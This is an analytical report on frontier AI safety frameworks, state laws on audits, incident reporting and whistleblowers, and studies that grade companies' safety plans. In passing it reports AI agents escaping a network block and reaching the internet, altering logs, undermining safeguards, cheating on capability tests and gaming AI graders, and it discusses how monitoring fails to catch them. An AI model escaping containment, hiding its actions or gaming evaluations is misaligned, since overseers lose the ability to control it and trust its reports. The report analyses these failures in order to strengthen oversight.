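An auditor compares what the developer promised with what it did. Under the Illinois law, the auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any important deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. In the invented case, an auditor could discover that staff ignored an alert their framework required them to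 act on, though perhaps not until months later.

The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the audit as part of a shift from asking companies to document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work. Companies do have to show this, but an auditor who checks compliance doesn't have to decide whether the processes are good enough, so a company with a badly set threshold could still pass.

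The audit has other limits. It covers the part of the law on frameworks and public statements but not the part containing the 72-hour rule, so an auditor would examine incident reporting mainly through what the developer promises about it in its framework. The developer may forbid auditors to copy documents or take notes. It also chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again the next year still has a reason to be lenient.

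DLA Piper (2026) describes a bipartisan federal draft, the Great American AI Act, that would deal with part of that problem. The federal government would license and oversee the organisations that audit developers, and an auditor could lose its licence for careless work. Virginia has told its officials to study a similar system.

Evaluators embedded in a company can see the most because they are there during the work. In the invented case, one might hear about the break-in on Monday morning and ask for the logs before anyone had edited them. How much they see depends on the access the company allows.

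California and Illinois protect employees who report serious dangers or breaches of the law, but only if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An ordinary programmer who happens to see an agent altering its logs might not be covered, though California's general whistleblower law may still protect that programmer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents anonymous internal reporting with monthly updates as something Illinois added, but California's SB 53 already requires it. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

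### The promises of September 2026

In September, OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. Its November agreements with four assessors only partly kept that promise. They give the assessors less access than Sam Altman had described, and they do not cover whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. An Illinois auditor will have to check that from 2028, so the two arrangements complement each other.

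On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

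The accord could bring outside auditors into these companies before Illinois requires them. Its value depends on details that the Illinois law spells out, such as which documents the auditor can see and whether the public can read the result. California's SB 53 could also give the accord some indirect force, because it forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company that falsely claimed to have passed an audit might be breaking that law.

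### Enforcement

In 2026, only California and the EU had enforceable rules of this kind. In California, only the Attorney General can seek the civil penalties. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that New York and Illinois expressly rule out lawsuits by private parties, while California employees can sue over retaliation. The delivery company in the example could not use any of these laws to claim its $2 million.

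On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to request information, demand access to a model or order a recall. Requests for information will probably be the most useful early on, because officials can ask how a company tested a model without first proving wrongdoing.

The public will find it hard to judge how well the laws work. All three states exempt incident reports from public-records laws, which helps companies to be frank and keeps attack methods from spreading. The states will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027 in California, in 2028 in New York and by January 2029 in Illinois. A low total could mean that agents rarely deceive their developers, that companies rarely notice when they do, or that companies interpret the legal definition of an incident narrowly.

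The penalties are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that could have to pay it, and delaying a major model by a week could easily cost more. The fine applies to each violation, so fines could add up, and a court case would be embarrassing. The European maximum is much higher, at €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

### Whether the law rewards vague plans

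Developers can face penalties under SB 53 for breaking their own frameworks, and critics object that this gives them a reason to promise little. Suppose one company writes that staff will clear a serious alert or stop the run within 30 minutes, and another writes that staff will respond "as appropriate". If both take two and a half hours, only the first has clearly broken its framework, even though its plan was better.

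OpenAI's documents show how vague wording can make a developer's commitments hard to enforce. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer approaches the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risk. OpenAI says it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which does not commit it to seeking any. The governance framework says that staff will handle incidents "as appropriate" under an internal plan, and it omits the 30-minute rule that OpenAI announced in August. Staff took far longer than 30 minutes on 20 September, but they probably did not violate the governance framework, which is the document that California can enforce.

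OpenAI's rule about halting development of a Critical model is also in the Preparedness Framework, not the governance framework. OpenAI says the two documents together describe its practices, so a prosecutor could argue that both are binding. But the company has named the governance framework as the one that meets California's requirement, and a court might well decide that only that document is binding.

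Defenders of these laws can reply that a developer can't leave out a difficult subject altogether, because the law lists what a framework must cover. It also can't quietly weaken the framework later, because it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The rule against misleading statements also applies to what a company says outside its framework. And because the frameworks are public, customers and journalists can see which company has promised the least.

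Lawmakers also have good reason not to write the plans themselves. Detailed rules would soon be out of date, and a company can revise its framework much faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

These replies show that SB 53 is better than no law, but developers still have an incentive to be vague. The EU code does more to remove that incentive by requiring a state-of-the-art framework with stated criteria for acceptable risk, and by letting the AI Office read the full text and ask questions. New York's office can also write more detailed rules, and the words "in detail" give it a basis for rejecting an empty answer.

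Lawmakers could require developers' plans to be specific and still let developers decide the details. For example, a law could require every developer to state in its framework how many minutes staff have to stop a run after a serious alert, who must give the order and what has to be true before work restarts. A developer could still choose 30 minutes or 300, but it would have to defend the number in public, and an auditor could check whether staff had met it.

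## What evidence shows that planning works

Showing that planning works requires evidence that the plan is good on paper, that the developer follows it, and that following it reduces harm. All three are needed because a company can ignore an excellent plan or follow one that does nothing to prevent harm. Outsiders know most about the plans, because developers publish them. They know much less about whether developers follow them, and very little about whether doing so reduces harm.

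### Grading frameworks on paper

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study so far, grades the frameworks of twelve companies that had signed the Seoul commitments. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, took their standard from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and describe it as aspirational. They scored each company from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria. They published their reasoning and the passages they relied on for all 780 scores, so readers who disagree can change a score and recalculate the result.

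The criteria cover four dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them (which includes setting tolerances and thresholds), treating them with safeguards, and governance. Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, with 24%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. Some gaps were common to nearly all the companies:

- Unknown risks: nine companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that were not already on their lists, and the other three scored at most 10%.
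- Risk tolerance: every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.
- Loss of control: the median score for measures against it was 6%.
- Independent checks: seven companies scored zero on internal audit. None promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

A company that matched the best score on every criterion would reach 54%, three times the median. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from companies not making commitments that a competitor has already made. But 16 of the 65 best scores belonged to companies outside the five leading developers, and a company can more easily promise to hold back a dangerous model if it is unlikely to build one soon.

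Stelling and colleagues also found that some frameworks had become vaguer. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework gave twice the 2020–2024 pace as an example of dangerously fast AI progress, while version 3.0 referred only to substantial acceleration from "historical rates". Google published no reason for the change, so outsiders can't tell whether it had learned that the figure was a poor one or wanted more discretion.

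The study measures whether a framework contains a commitment, so a company that set a clear threshold far too high would still score well. It is also partly out of date because it graded Anthropic's policy before the company removed its promise to pause. G42's third place calls for some caution because SaferAI, as the study discloses, helped G42 write its framework.

### How the weights change the ranking

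Each dimension counts for a quarter of the total. Anthropic leads narrowly because of its governance score, which was 49% to OpenAI's 35%. If only the other three dimensions are averaged, OpenAI leads Anthropic by 33% to 29%, and G42 falls from third to fifth.

The weights within each dimension matter too. Having an oversight body outside the board counts for 2.5% of the total. Anthropic got three-quarters of the credit for its Long-Term Benefit Trust and OpenAI got none, a difference of about 1.9 points, which is more than Anthropic's overall lead. A policy of halting development when safeguards aren't ready counts for only 3.25%. Someone who thinks the power to halt development matters most could reasonably produce a different ranking.

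A one-point lead therefore means very little, but larger differences are more reliable. For example, Anthropic scored higher than Cohere in all four dimensions, so it would stay ahead under any weighting.

### A panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers what companies do as well as what they promise in their frameworks. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute gathered evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators in six domains, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then across domains.

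No company got more than a C+. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. DeepSeek and Mistral had no safety framework, and the reviewers found nothing in xAI's that connected crossing a threshold to a decision about release.

The table compares the two assessments for the five companies that appear in both, and adds G42. The third column shows the average described above, which excludes governance.

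| Company | Stelling and colleagues, overall | Without governance | Future of Life Institute, overall | Its grade for the safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 29% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% | C | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | 20% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 23% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | F | D |

Both assessments put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, but this agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the institute used indicators and some evidence from SaferAI when it assessed frameworks. They rate Google and Meta differently. Stelling and colleagues had already noticed such a difference between their results and earlier scorecards. They attribute it to their focus on explicit commitments, since other assessments also give credit for published research and test results.

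A panel can recognise when a commitment is badly designed, which a checklist would miss. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. One indicator also measures whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, but a company could reject that policy and still run its tests carefully.

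Both assessments followed a proposal in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). Its seven criteria assess whether a framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders can check. The paper proposes grades from A to F but does not grade any frameworks. It suggests that auditors with access to confidential information and key staff could use the rubric, but neither later assessment had that access.

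Reviewers' lack of access limits what any scorecard can show. The institute's reviewers rated OpenAI best at risk assessment, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. A week before that cutoff, agents in training at OpenAI had got around the company's block on internet access, but OpenAI had not yet made this public.

### Whether companies keep their promises

The Seoul commitment to publish a framework by early 2025 is the easiest promise to check. Two of the companies that missed the deadline, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), still had no framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

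Most promises are harder to check. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined eight commitments that 15 companies made to the Biden administration in 2023 and that Apple joined in 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the text, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports, so each company could control its score by deciding what to publish.

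The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple lowest with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Some signatories also build few models of their own and have little to protect. The study shows that outsiders could confirm only about half of what these companies had promised, so the true rate of compliance could be much higher, though it could also be lower because the researchers had to accept the companies' own statements as true.

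Public records also show some clear lapses. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests, although xAI had promised in its framework to share its test results. An earlier draft of the framework set specific thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyber capability. The final version, published a month after the release, left the thresholds out. The draft wasn't binding, but removing a limit that a model has just exceeded makes the company's remaining promises less credible.

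Other lapses are known only because someone inside the company disclosed them. OpenAI reported that its staff overran the 30-minute limit for stopping a run in September 2026. It also told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute's reviewers considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but thought the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

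Such cases show that companies sometimes break their promises or violate their own policies, but not how often. A skipped test may leave no public trace for journalists to notice, unlike a missing model card. The companies that disclose most will also appear to have the most lapses. Illinois's annual audits should eventually allow a fairer comparison, because auditors will look for lapses that companies have not announced.

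### Whether OpenAI's framework guarantees anything

A company's safety plan must contain commitments before anyone can check whether the company kept them. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that OpenAI's April 2025 framework guarantees no safety practices. They sorted its clauses, from weakest to strongest, into those that allow, encourage, request or demand an action, and counted something as a demand only if nobody can work around it. They found clauses that request actions but none that demand them.

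Their main evidence is that the chief executive controls funding for testing and can overrule or bypass the Safety Advisory Group. As they read the framework, he could skip an evaluation or release a model against advice without violating it, and the board would not have to reverse his decision.

Some of their other findings are weaker. Almost no company policy could pass their test for a demand, because the people who run a company can usually change or ignore its policies. They object that the framework prioritises only 3 of the 24 categories in a general list of AI risks, but many of the others, such as declining job quality, fall outside its purpose of preventing sudden, severe harm. They also conclude that OpenAI "encourages" the release of models with Medium capability, partly because it removed the Medium label, which does not amount to encouragement.

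The finding about the chief executive still holds, however, and it affects every attempt to measure compliance. If a framework permits both releasing a model and holding it back, an auditor will find that the company complied either way. The Future of Life Institute recommends removing the leadership's power to override the advisory group.

Defenders of such frameworks can reply that developers need discretion because they understand the risks poorly. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that flexible wording may be appropriate if a framework is mainly a tool for learning. They also acknowledge that some people think rigid commitments distort risk assessment, a concern that was one of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its promise to pause. Discretion can also make a company more careful, as when OpenAI took the precaution of treating ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology.

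This is a good argument for letting a developer choose its tests and safeguards, but not for letting it decide whether to test at all. A developer could promise to assess every new frontier model before its staff use the model widely, and to publish the reasons whenever the chief executive rejects the advisers' recommendation. It could keep both promises without knowing which dangers will appear next.

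### Whether following a plan reduces harm

More than three years after Anthropic published the first safety framework, no frontier model had caused a catastrophe on the scale that frameworks aim to prevent. This is only weak evidence that frameworks work. Suppose the chance of such a catastrophe is 2% a year without frameworks and 1% with them. The chance of three years without one is then about 94% without frameworks and 97% with them. Someone who initially gave equal odds to frameworks halving the risk and having no effect should, after three such years, be only about 51% confident that they halve it.

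Waiting longer would not provide much more evidence. With the same figures, even a century without a catastrophe would be only 2.8 times as likely if frameworks worked as if they didn't. Many of the models released since 2023 were also probably too weak to cause a catastrophe, so their harmlessness is not evidence for or against the plans.

Researchers can't test AI preparedness plans in the usual way, by comparing companies that have a plan with similar companies that don't. All the leading American developers have one. The companies without one, such as DeepSeek and Mistral, have mostly had less capable models, so they would probably have caused less harm anyway. A developer that writes a detailed plan may also employ more safety staff, and any reduction in harm could be due to the staff rather than the plan.

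Disclosure distorts the comparison further. A company with good monitoring finds and reports more incidents than one that isn't looking, so the safer company can appear more dangerous. Comparing one company before and after it adopts a plan is also difficult, because its models change at the same time. An OpenAI model reached the internet in September, after the August improvements, but this doesn't show that the improvements were useless, because there might have been five such breaches without them.

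Wang and colleagues had the same problem in their study of the White House commitments. A company that ran a bug bounty scored a point even if it would have run one without the commitment. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show what they did differently because of it. These reports would be useful, though a company can't always know what it would otherwise have done, and it has an incentive to exaggerate the difference.

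There is some weaker evidence that planning works. OpenAI's cyber threshold contributed to its decision to restrict work on Astra in August, so a plan can change what a company does. Tests show that certain safeguards stop specific attacks. OpenAI also detected its September breach much faster than the one in July, but these are only two incidents, and they involved different models.

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung suggest asking whether each step linking a plan to reduced risk is logical and supported by evidence. They rank experiments and case studies above expert opinion, and warn that scientific evidence will often not exist yet. By that standard, the claim that monitoring and isolation reduce ordinary breaches has reasonable support, but the claim that frameworks reduce the risk of catastrophe is supported almost entirely by reasoning.

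### Data that would settle more

Incidents and near misses are much more common than catastrophes, so researchers can learn from them sooner. In its comments on OpenAI's first framework, SaferAI asked developers to report incidents to one another so that they could all improve their practices. It also wanted OpenAI to measure its safety culture with methods from the nuclear industry.

A count of incidents is useful only if readers know how much activity produced it. The roughly 30 incidents that developers disclosed between July and October 2026 could have come from a thousand training runs or a million. Developers should report breaches and near misses per training run, along with the number of agents and how long they worked, because a run with 10,000 agents has far more chances for an incident than a run with ten.

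Developers should report how much their monitoring detects. In an invented example, a developer improves its isolation and monitoring at the same time.

| Per 1,000 runs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Actual breaches | 40 | 20 |
| Share that the monitoring detects | 40% | 80% |
| Breaches in the company's records | 16 | 16 |

The new isolation has halved the number of breaches, but the number recorded has not changed. The developer could correct for this by running the new monitoring on the old records, as OpenAI did with records from July, so that it compares both periods using the same detector.

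A better method is to create the missing control group by adding a new safeguard to a random half of runs while keeping the existing protections on all of them. The model and the monitoring would be the same in both groups. The developer would need about 1,100 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recorded breaches from 4% of runs to 2%. That is realistic for a company that runs thousands of agent tasks. It would have to keep the groups separate, since agents that share a service can affect one another's runs.

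Researchers could test safeguards against misuse with a similar experiment. They could give one group of novices a model with its filters on, a second group the same model with its filters off, and a third group only the internet, then compare how well the groups do on safe laboratory tasks. This would measure how much of the model's help the filters remove. According to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, none of the nine companies had run even a basic trial of whether its flagship model helps people do harm.

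Developers could also publish how often a safety review delays, changes or stops a project. If reviewers approve every one of 200 proposals without changes, the proposals may have been excellent or the reviews may be a formality. An outside expert could find out which by reading a random sample of the proposals.

Even good data on small incidents would leave some doubt about large ones. A network block that stops ordinary agents from accidentally reaching the internet may not stop a more capable agent that is trying to get past it. Researchers can reduce this doubt by recording how serious each near miss was and which safeguard stopped it. If many near misses are stopped only by the last safeguard, the developer is closer to a serious accident than its low incident rate suggests.

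## Whether planning keeps pace with capability

Critics say that models outgrow rules, tests and safeguards faster than developers can replace them, so preparedness planning falls behind. Suppose evaluators take nine months to build a biology test, and models saturate it six months after it is ready. If the evaluators start on the next test only when the last one stops working, they will have no useful test for nine months out of every fifteen. Whether this happens in practice depends on how fast models improve and how fast plans change.

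### How fast models improve

The usual measure is METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated that the horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, but about every 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gave a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, though a correction in March lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

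Later estimates of the doubling time are mostly around four months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives 4.2 months for the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Recent models were ahead of the earlier trend on the institute's own cyber tasks.

These estimates are much less certain than they look. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) compares two Anthropic models released two and a half months apart. The horizon was about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which would mean a doubling every two months. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true change could be anywhere from almost nothing to a thirteenfold increase. METR has few very long tasks, and for many of them it has only estimated how long a person would need.

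The problem has since got worse, and the critics are already right about tests. METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and cheating made its figure for GPT-5.6 Sol almost meaningless. In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

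OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, and classified Astra as Critical on 1 September. It therefore had just under seven months to get from one set of safeguards to the next. That interval is only a rough guide to how quickly capability grew, because the February decision was a precaution and OpenAI had suspected since 7 August that Astra might be Critical.

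Progress may also be speeding up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, summarises METR's study inside Anthropic. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI systems' own research probably caused most of the acceleration.

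Anthropic's threshold for AI research includes a doubling in the speed of progress, plausibly because of automation. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. The estimate supports her view, but the lower end of its range is well short of a doubling. Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow the acceleration, so outsiders can't judge how long it will last.

### How fast the plans change

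OpenAI called its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* "a living document" when it published it on 18 December 2023. It replaced the framework almost 16 months later, on 15 April 2025, partly so that evaluations could keep up with more frequent model releases. After another 16 months, on 18 August 2026, the company announced that it was rewriting the framework again.

Press accounts of the announcement were harsher about the framework than OpenAI was. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of it dated back to 2023, and Constantin wrote that it no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) called it obsolete for models that can hack on their own. OpenAI said it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the framework. The 2025 revision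 had changed the risk categories and levels, so the framework was not simply left over from 2023.

Still, the framework had two serious gaps by August. OpenAI had never written the Critical standard that the framework required safeguards to meet. The framework also concentrated on models' capabilities, but the trouble in July came from agents' behavior during a test. A plan can therefore fall behind when models pass its highest level or cause a kind of trouble it barely covers.

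By early December 2026 there was no sign that the new version of OpenAI's framework had appeared. The company had described many new requirements in November, including safety cases. It had also released GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.2 models since announcing the rewrite. Its practice was changing much faster than its framework. For example, it extended its monitoring to all tool-using training and evaluation of its stronger models within about a month of discovering the Hugging Face break-in.

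That speed is welcome, but a rule in a blog post is easier to drop than one in a framework. Outsiders also have to piece the current rules together from several announcements. eWeek points out that it is still unclear whether OpenAI will turn its emergency safeguards into permanent requirements.

### How far models move between revisions

If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, the 16 months between the first and second versions of OpenAI's framework allow four doublings, a 16-fold increase. At that rate, if models could complete one-hour tasks when OpenAI published the first version, their successors could complete 16-hour tasks when it published the second.

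If task length doubles every seven months, it doubles about 2.3 times over the same period, making tasks about five times as long. The table shows the growth at both rates over other intervals.

| Interval | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month: OpenAI's extension of its monitoring in 2026 | 1.2 times as long | 1.1 times |
| 12 months: an annual review | 8 times | 3.3 times |
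| 16 months: between OpenAI's first two versions | 16 times | 5 times |
| 19.5 months: age of version 2 at the start of December 2026 | 29 times | 7 times |

Even at the slower rate, by the time developers revise their frameworks, models are much more capable than the ones they planned for in the last version. But danger does not rise in proportion to the length of the tasks a model can complete. If a skilled person needs 20 hours to break into a power company, an increase from one-hour to 16-hour tasks may make little difference to whether a model can do it, while the next doubling, to 32 hours, could make a large difference.

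METR's tasks also come from software work, so results on them provide little evidence about biology. In a laboratory trial, novices with AI did no better at the core biology tasks than novices without it. The time horizon also doesn't account for safeguards. A developer that improves its filters and isolation quickly enough can reduce the danger while the model's abilities grow.

The calculation also treats every part of a plan as aging at the same rate. A threshold that describes a dangerous ability stays current as models approach it, since that is when it becomes useful. OpenAI's 2025 definition of Critical cyber capability still worked in August 2026, when staff used it to identify Astra as a possible case. Tests, safeguards and assumptions about what a model can't do become outdated much faster.

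### The case that planning is behind

Miles Brundage made the best-known version of the criticism in October 2024, when he left his job advising OpenAI on its readiness for highly capable AI. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready, and that the world wasn't either. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial, and he distinguished it from the question of whether OpenAI and the world were on track to be ready in time.

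That distinction makes the claim weaker than it sounds on its own. A company can reasonably be unready for a model that nobody has built. The events of 2026 are better evidence, because OpenAI was already running the models by then.

OpenAI told reporters in August that the Hugging Face break-in had underscored "the urgency to bring safety and security up to model capabilities", according to Fortune. This implies that its safety and security lagged behind its models' capabilities. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said that "for AI, you should expect the unexpected".

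Statements like these deserve some caution, because a company that calls its models dangerously capable is also advertising them. OpenAI's timeline of the break-in, which includes weeks of early warnings, is more convincing.

thezvi had raised a related objection to the 2025 framework, arguing that a developer should track risks long before they become problems. The framework set no threshold for a model's ability to undermine safeguards, and the July agents went on to do just that. A threshold might not have prevented that, but it would have required someone to measure the ability and decide in advance what to do about it.

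### The case for leaving work until later

Defenders of if-then planning can reply that it is meant to postpone work until the work is needed, because a safeguard designed years early may not fit the models that developers end up building. For example, OpenAI's first framework defined four levels of persuasion risk, and the company abandoned them 16 months later.

If-then planning also lets a developer hold a model back until its safeguards are ready, as OpenAI did with Astra in August. Planning had lagged behind capability, but the main result was a delay. A lag becomes dangerous when the developer doesn't notice it or isn't willing to wait.

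OpenAI did not notice the lag in July. It says it had focused its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, so it did not monitor some work in which models used tools. The if-then defence therefore depends on the developer recognising when the "if" condition has been met, which gets harder as models approach the maximum scores on tests.

The defence also applies to only some of the work. It makes sense to postpone an expensive safeguard, but deciding what it must achieve costs little and takes a few people a few weeks. OpenAI could have written its Critical standard at any time after April 2025 without buying new servers.

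Another reply is that progress has been slower than some people expected. Greenblatt had thought that models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but they didn't. He concluded that progress that year was probably somewhat, but not much, faster than the historical rate. However, Opus 4.6 passed eight hours on METR's central estimate about six months after that August. The six-month delay helps planners, but it is much shorter than the 16 months OpenAI has taken between revisions.

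Forecasts have also been too low. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. Seven weeks later, Opus 4.6 had reached about half that, and she considered her forecast much too conservative. Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic.

The best evidence for slower progress comes from inside the companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that METR's tasks overstate what models can do because a computer must be able to mark the answers right or wrong, and real work is messier. He points to OpenAI's records of its own research tasks, where the length of task that models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart or the *AI 2027* scenario had predicted.

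Four months of data from one company can't settle the matter, and Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration. But his argument is a good reason to doubt that models will soon do a research team's work unaided. It is less reassuring about hacking, because an intruder either gets into a network or doesn't, and can usually try again. That makes hacking more like METR's tidy tasks than most research is. A developer could reasonably use the slower trend to plan for automated research and the faster one to plan cyber safeguards.

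### Closing the gap

#### Margins below a threshold

Developers can start building a safeguard before a model reaches a threshold, but they need to know how early to start. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 40-hour hacking tasks, and the safeguard takes 12 months to build. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it will grow eightfold in that time, so the developer has to start when models can complete five-hour tasks. If it doubles every seven months, the developer can wait until models can complete tasks of about 12 hours.

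If a developer plans for the fast trend but progress follows the slow one, its safeguard will be ready nine months early. The opposite mistake would make it five months late. Planning for the fast trend is better unless the safeguard is very expensive to maintain. An early trigger also falls within the range METR can still measure, while 40 hours does not.

Google's alert thresholds apply this idea, but they are only slightly below its critical levels. A margin this small leaves enough time to add extra monitoring, which a company can do in weeks, but not to protect model weights against a state, which could take years.

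#### Review dates

A fixed date prevents a company from putting off a revision indefinitely, and the EU's code of practice requires a review at least once a year. By the table's figures, models could be handling tasks three to eight times as long a year later. Reviewing a whole framework every three months would keep up better, but staff would spend much of their time rewriting rules they had barely used.

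Tying particular updates to particular events would be more efficient. For example, a rule could require a developer to finish its standard for Critical once its first model reaches High. Under that rule, OpenAI would have started in February 2026, six months before it first had doubts about Astra.

#### Safeguards built early

The July break-in suggests that some lag has little to do with engineering, since OpenAI already had suitable review software but had not applied it to the model that escaped. With monitoring costs of about 20%, a company that starts early spends a substantial amount while its models may still be harmless. That expense is justified for agents that can run code, given how badly OpenAI misjudged this one. When a safeguard is expensive and the danger is distant, a developer could build and test the safeguard on a small scale first, then expand it when models reach the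 margin.

#### Slower development

Slowing development gives planners more time, but the delays so far have been short. InfoCom reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision it said was unrelated to any safety incident. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 27% in six weeks. A year-long security project would take almost nine times as long as the delay.

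A limit that depends on readiness would address the problem more directly, because developers would have to hold a model back until the safeguards were ready. Pachocki proposed one on 22 November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) explains that developers would agree not to pass a certain level of capability until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example with a successor to today's methods of reading a model's reasoning.

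He would base the limit partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). On OpenAI's main data, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on a logarithmic scale and GPT-4 about 0.91. Once scores fell below 0.8, OpenAI saw what Pachocki calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and it expects more between 0.68 and 0.7. A developer can track perplexity during training, so it could provide an earlier warning than tests of the finished model.

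The proposal has weaknesses, most of which Pachocki acknowledges. Companies use different data, so their scores are hard to compare, and perplexity doesn't correspond directly to particular abilities. A model that reasons step by step can become more capable without its perplexity improving. InfoCom adds that outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures, which come from its private code. Perplexity is therefore better used to trigger a closer look than as the limit itself.

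No other developer had publicly agreed to the idea when Pachocki published it. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called more broadly for shared limits, which developers could adjust as safety methods improved. OpenAI said its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it hadn't known whether other companies were applying comparable standards. A shared limit would reduce that disadvantage if rivals kept to it.

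#### Faster planning

OpenAI also hopes to speed up planning. It expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, so that safeguards improve along with capability. This could shorten the wait for new tests and software fixes, which models can already help write.

It also means relying on models whose behaviour is in question. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when that isn't what the user wanted. A model with that habit could write a safeguard that passes every automated check and still fails against a real attack. People would have to test some of the work themselves, which they can't do much faster than before.
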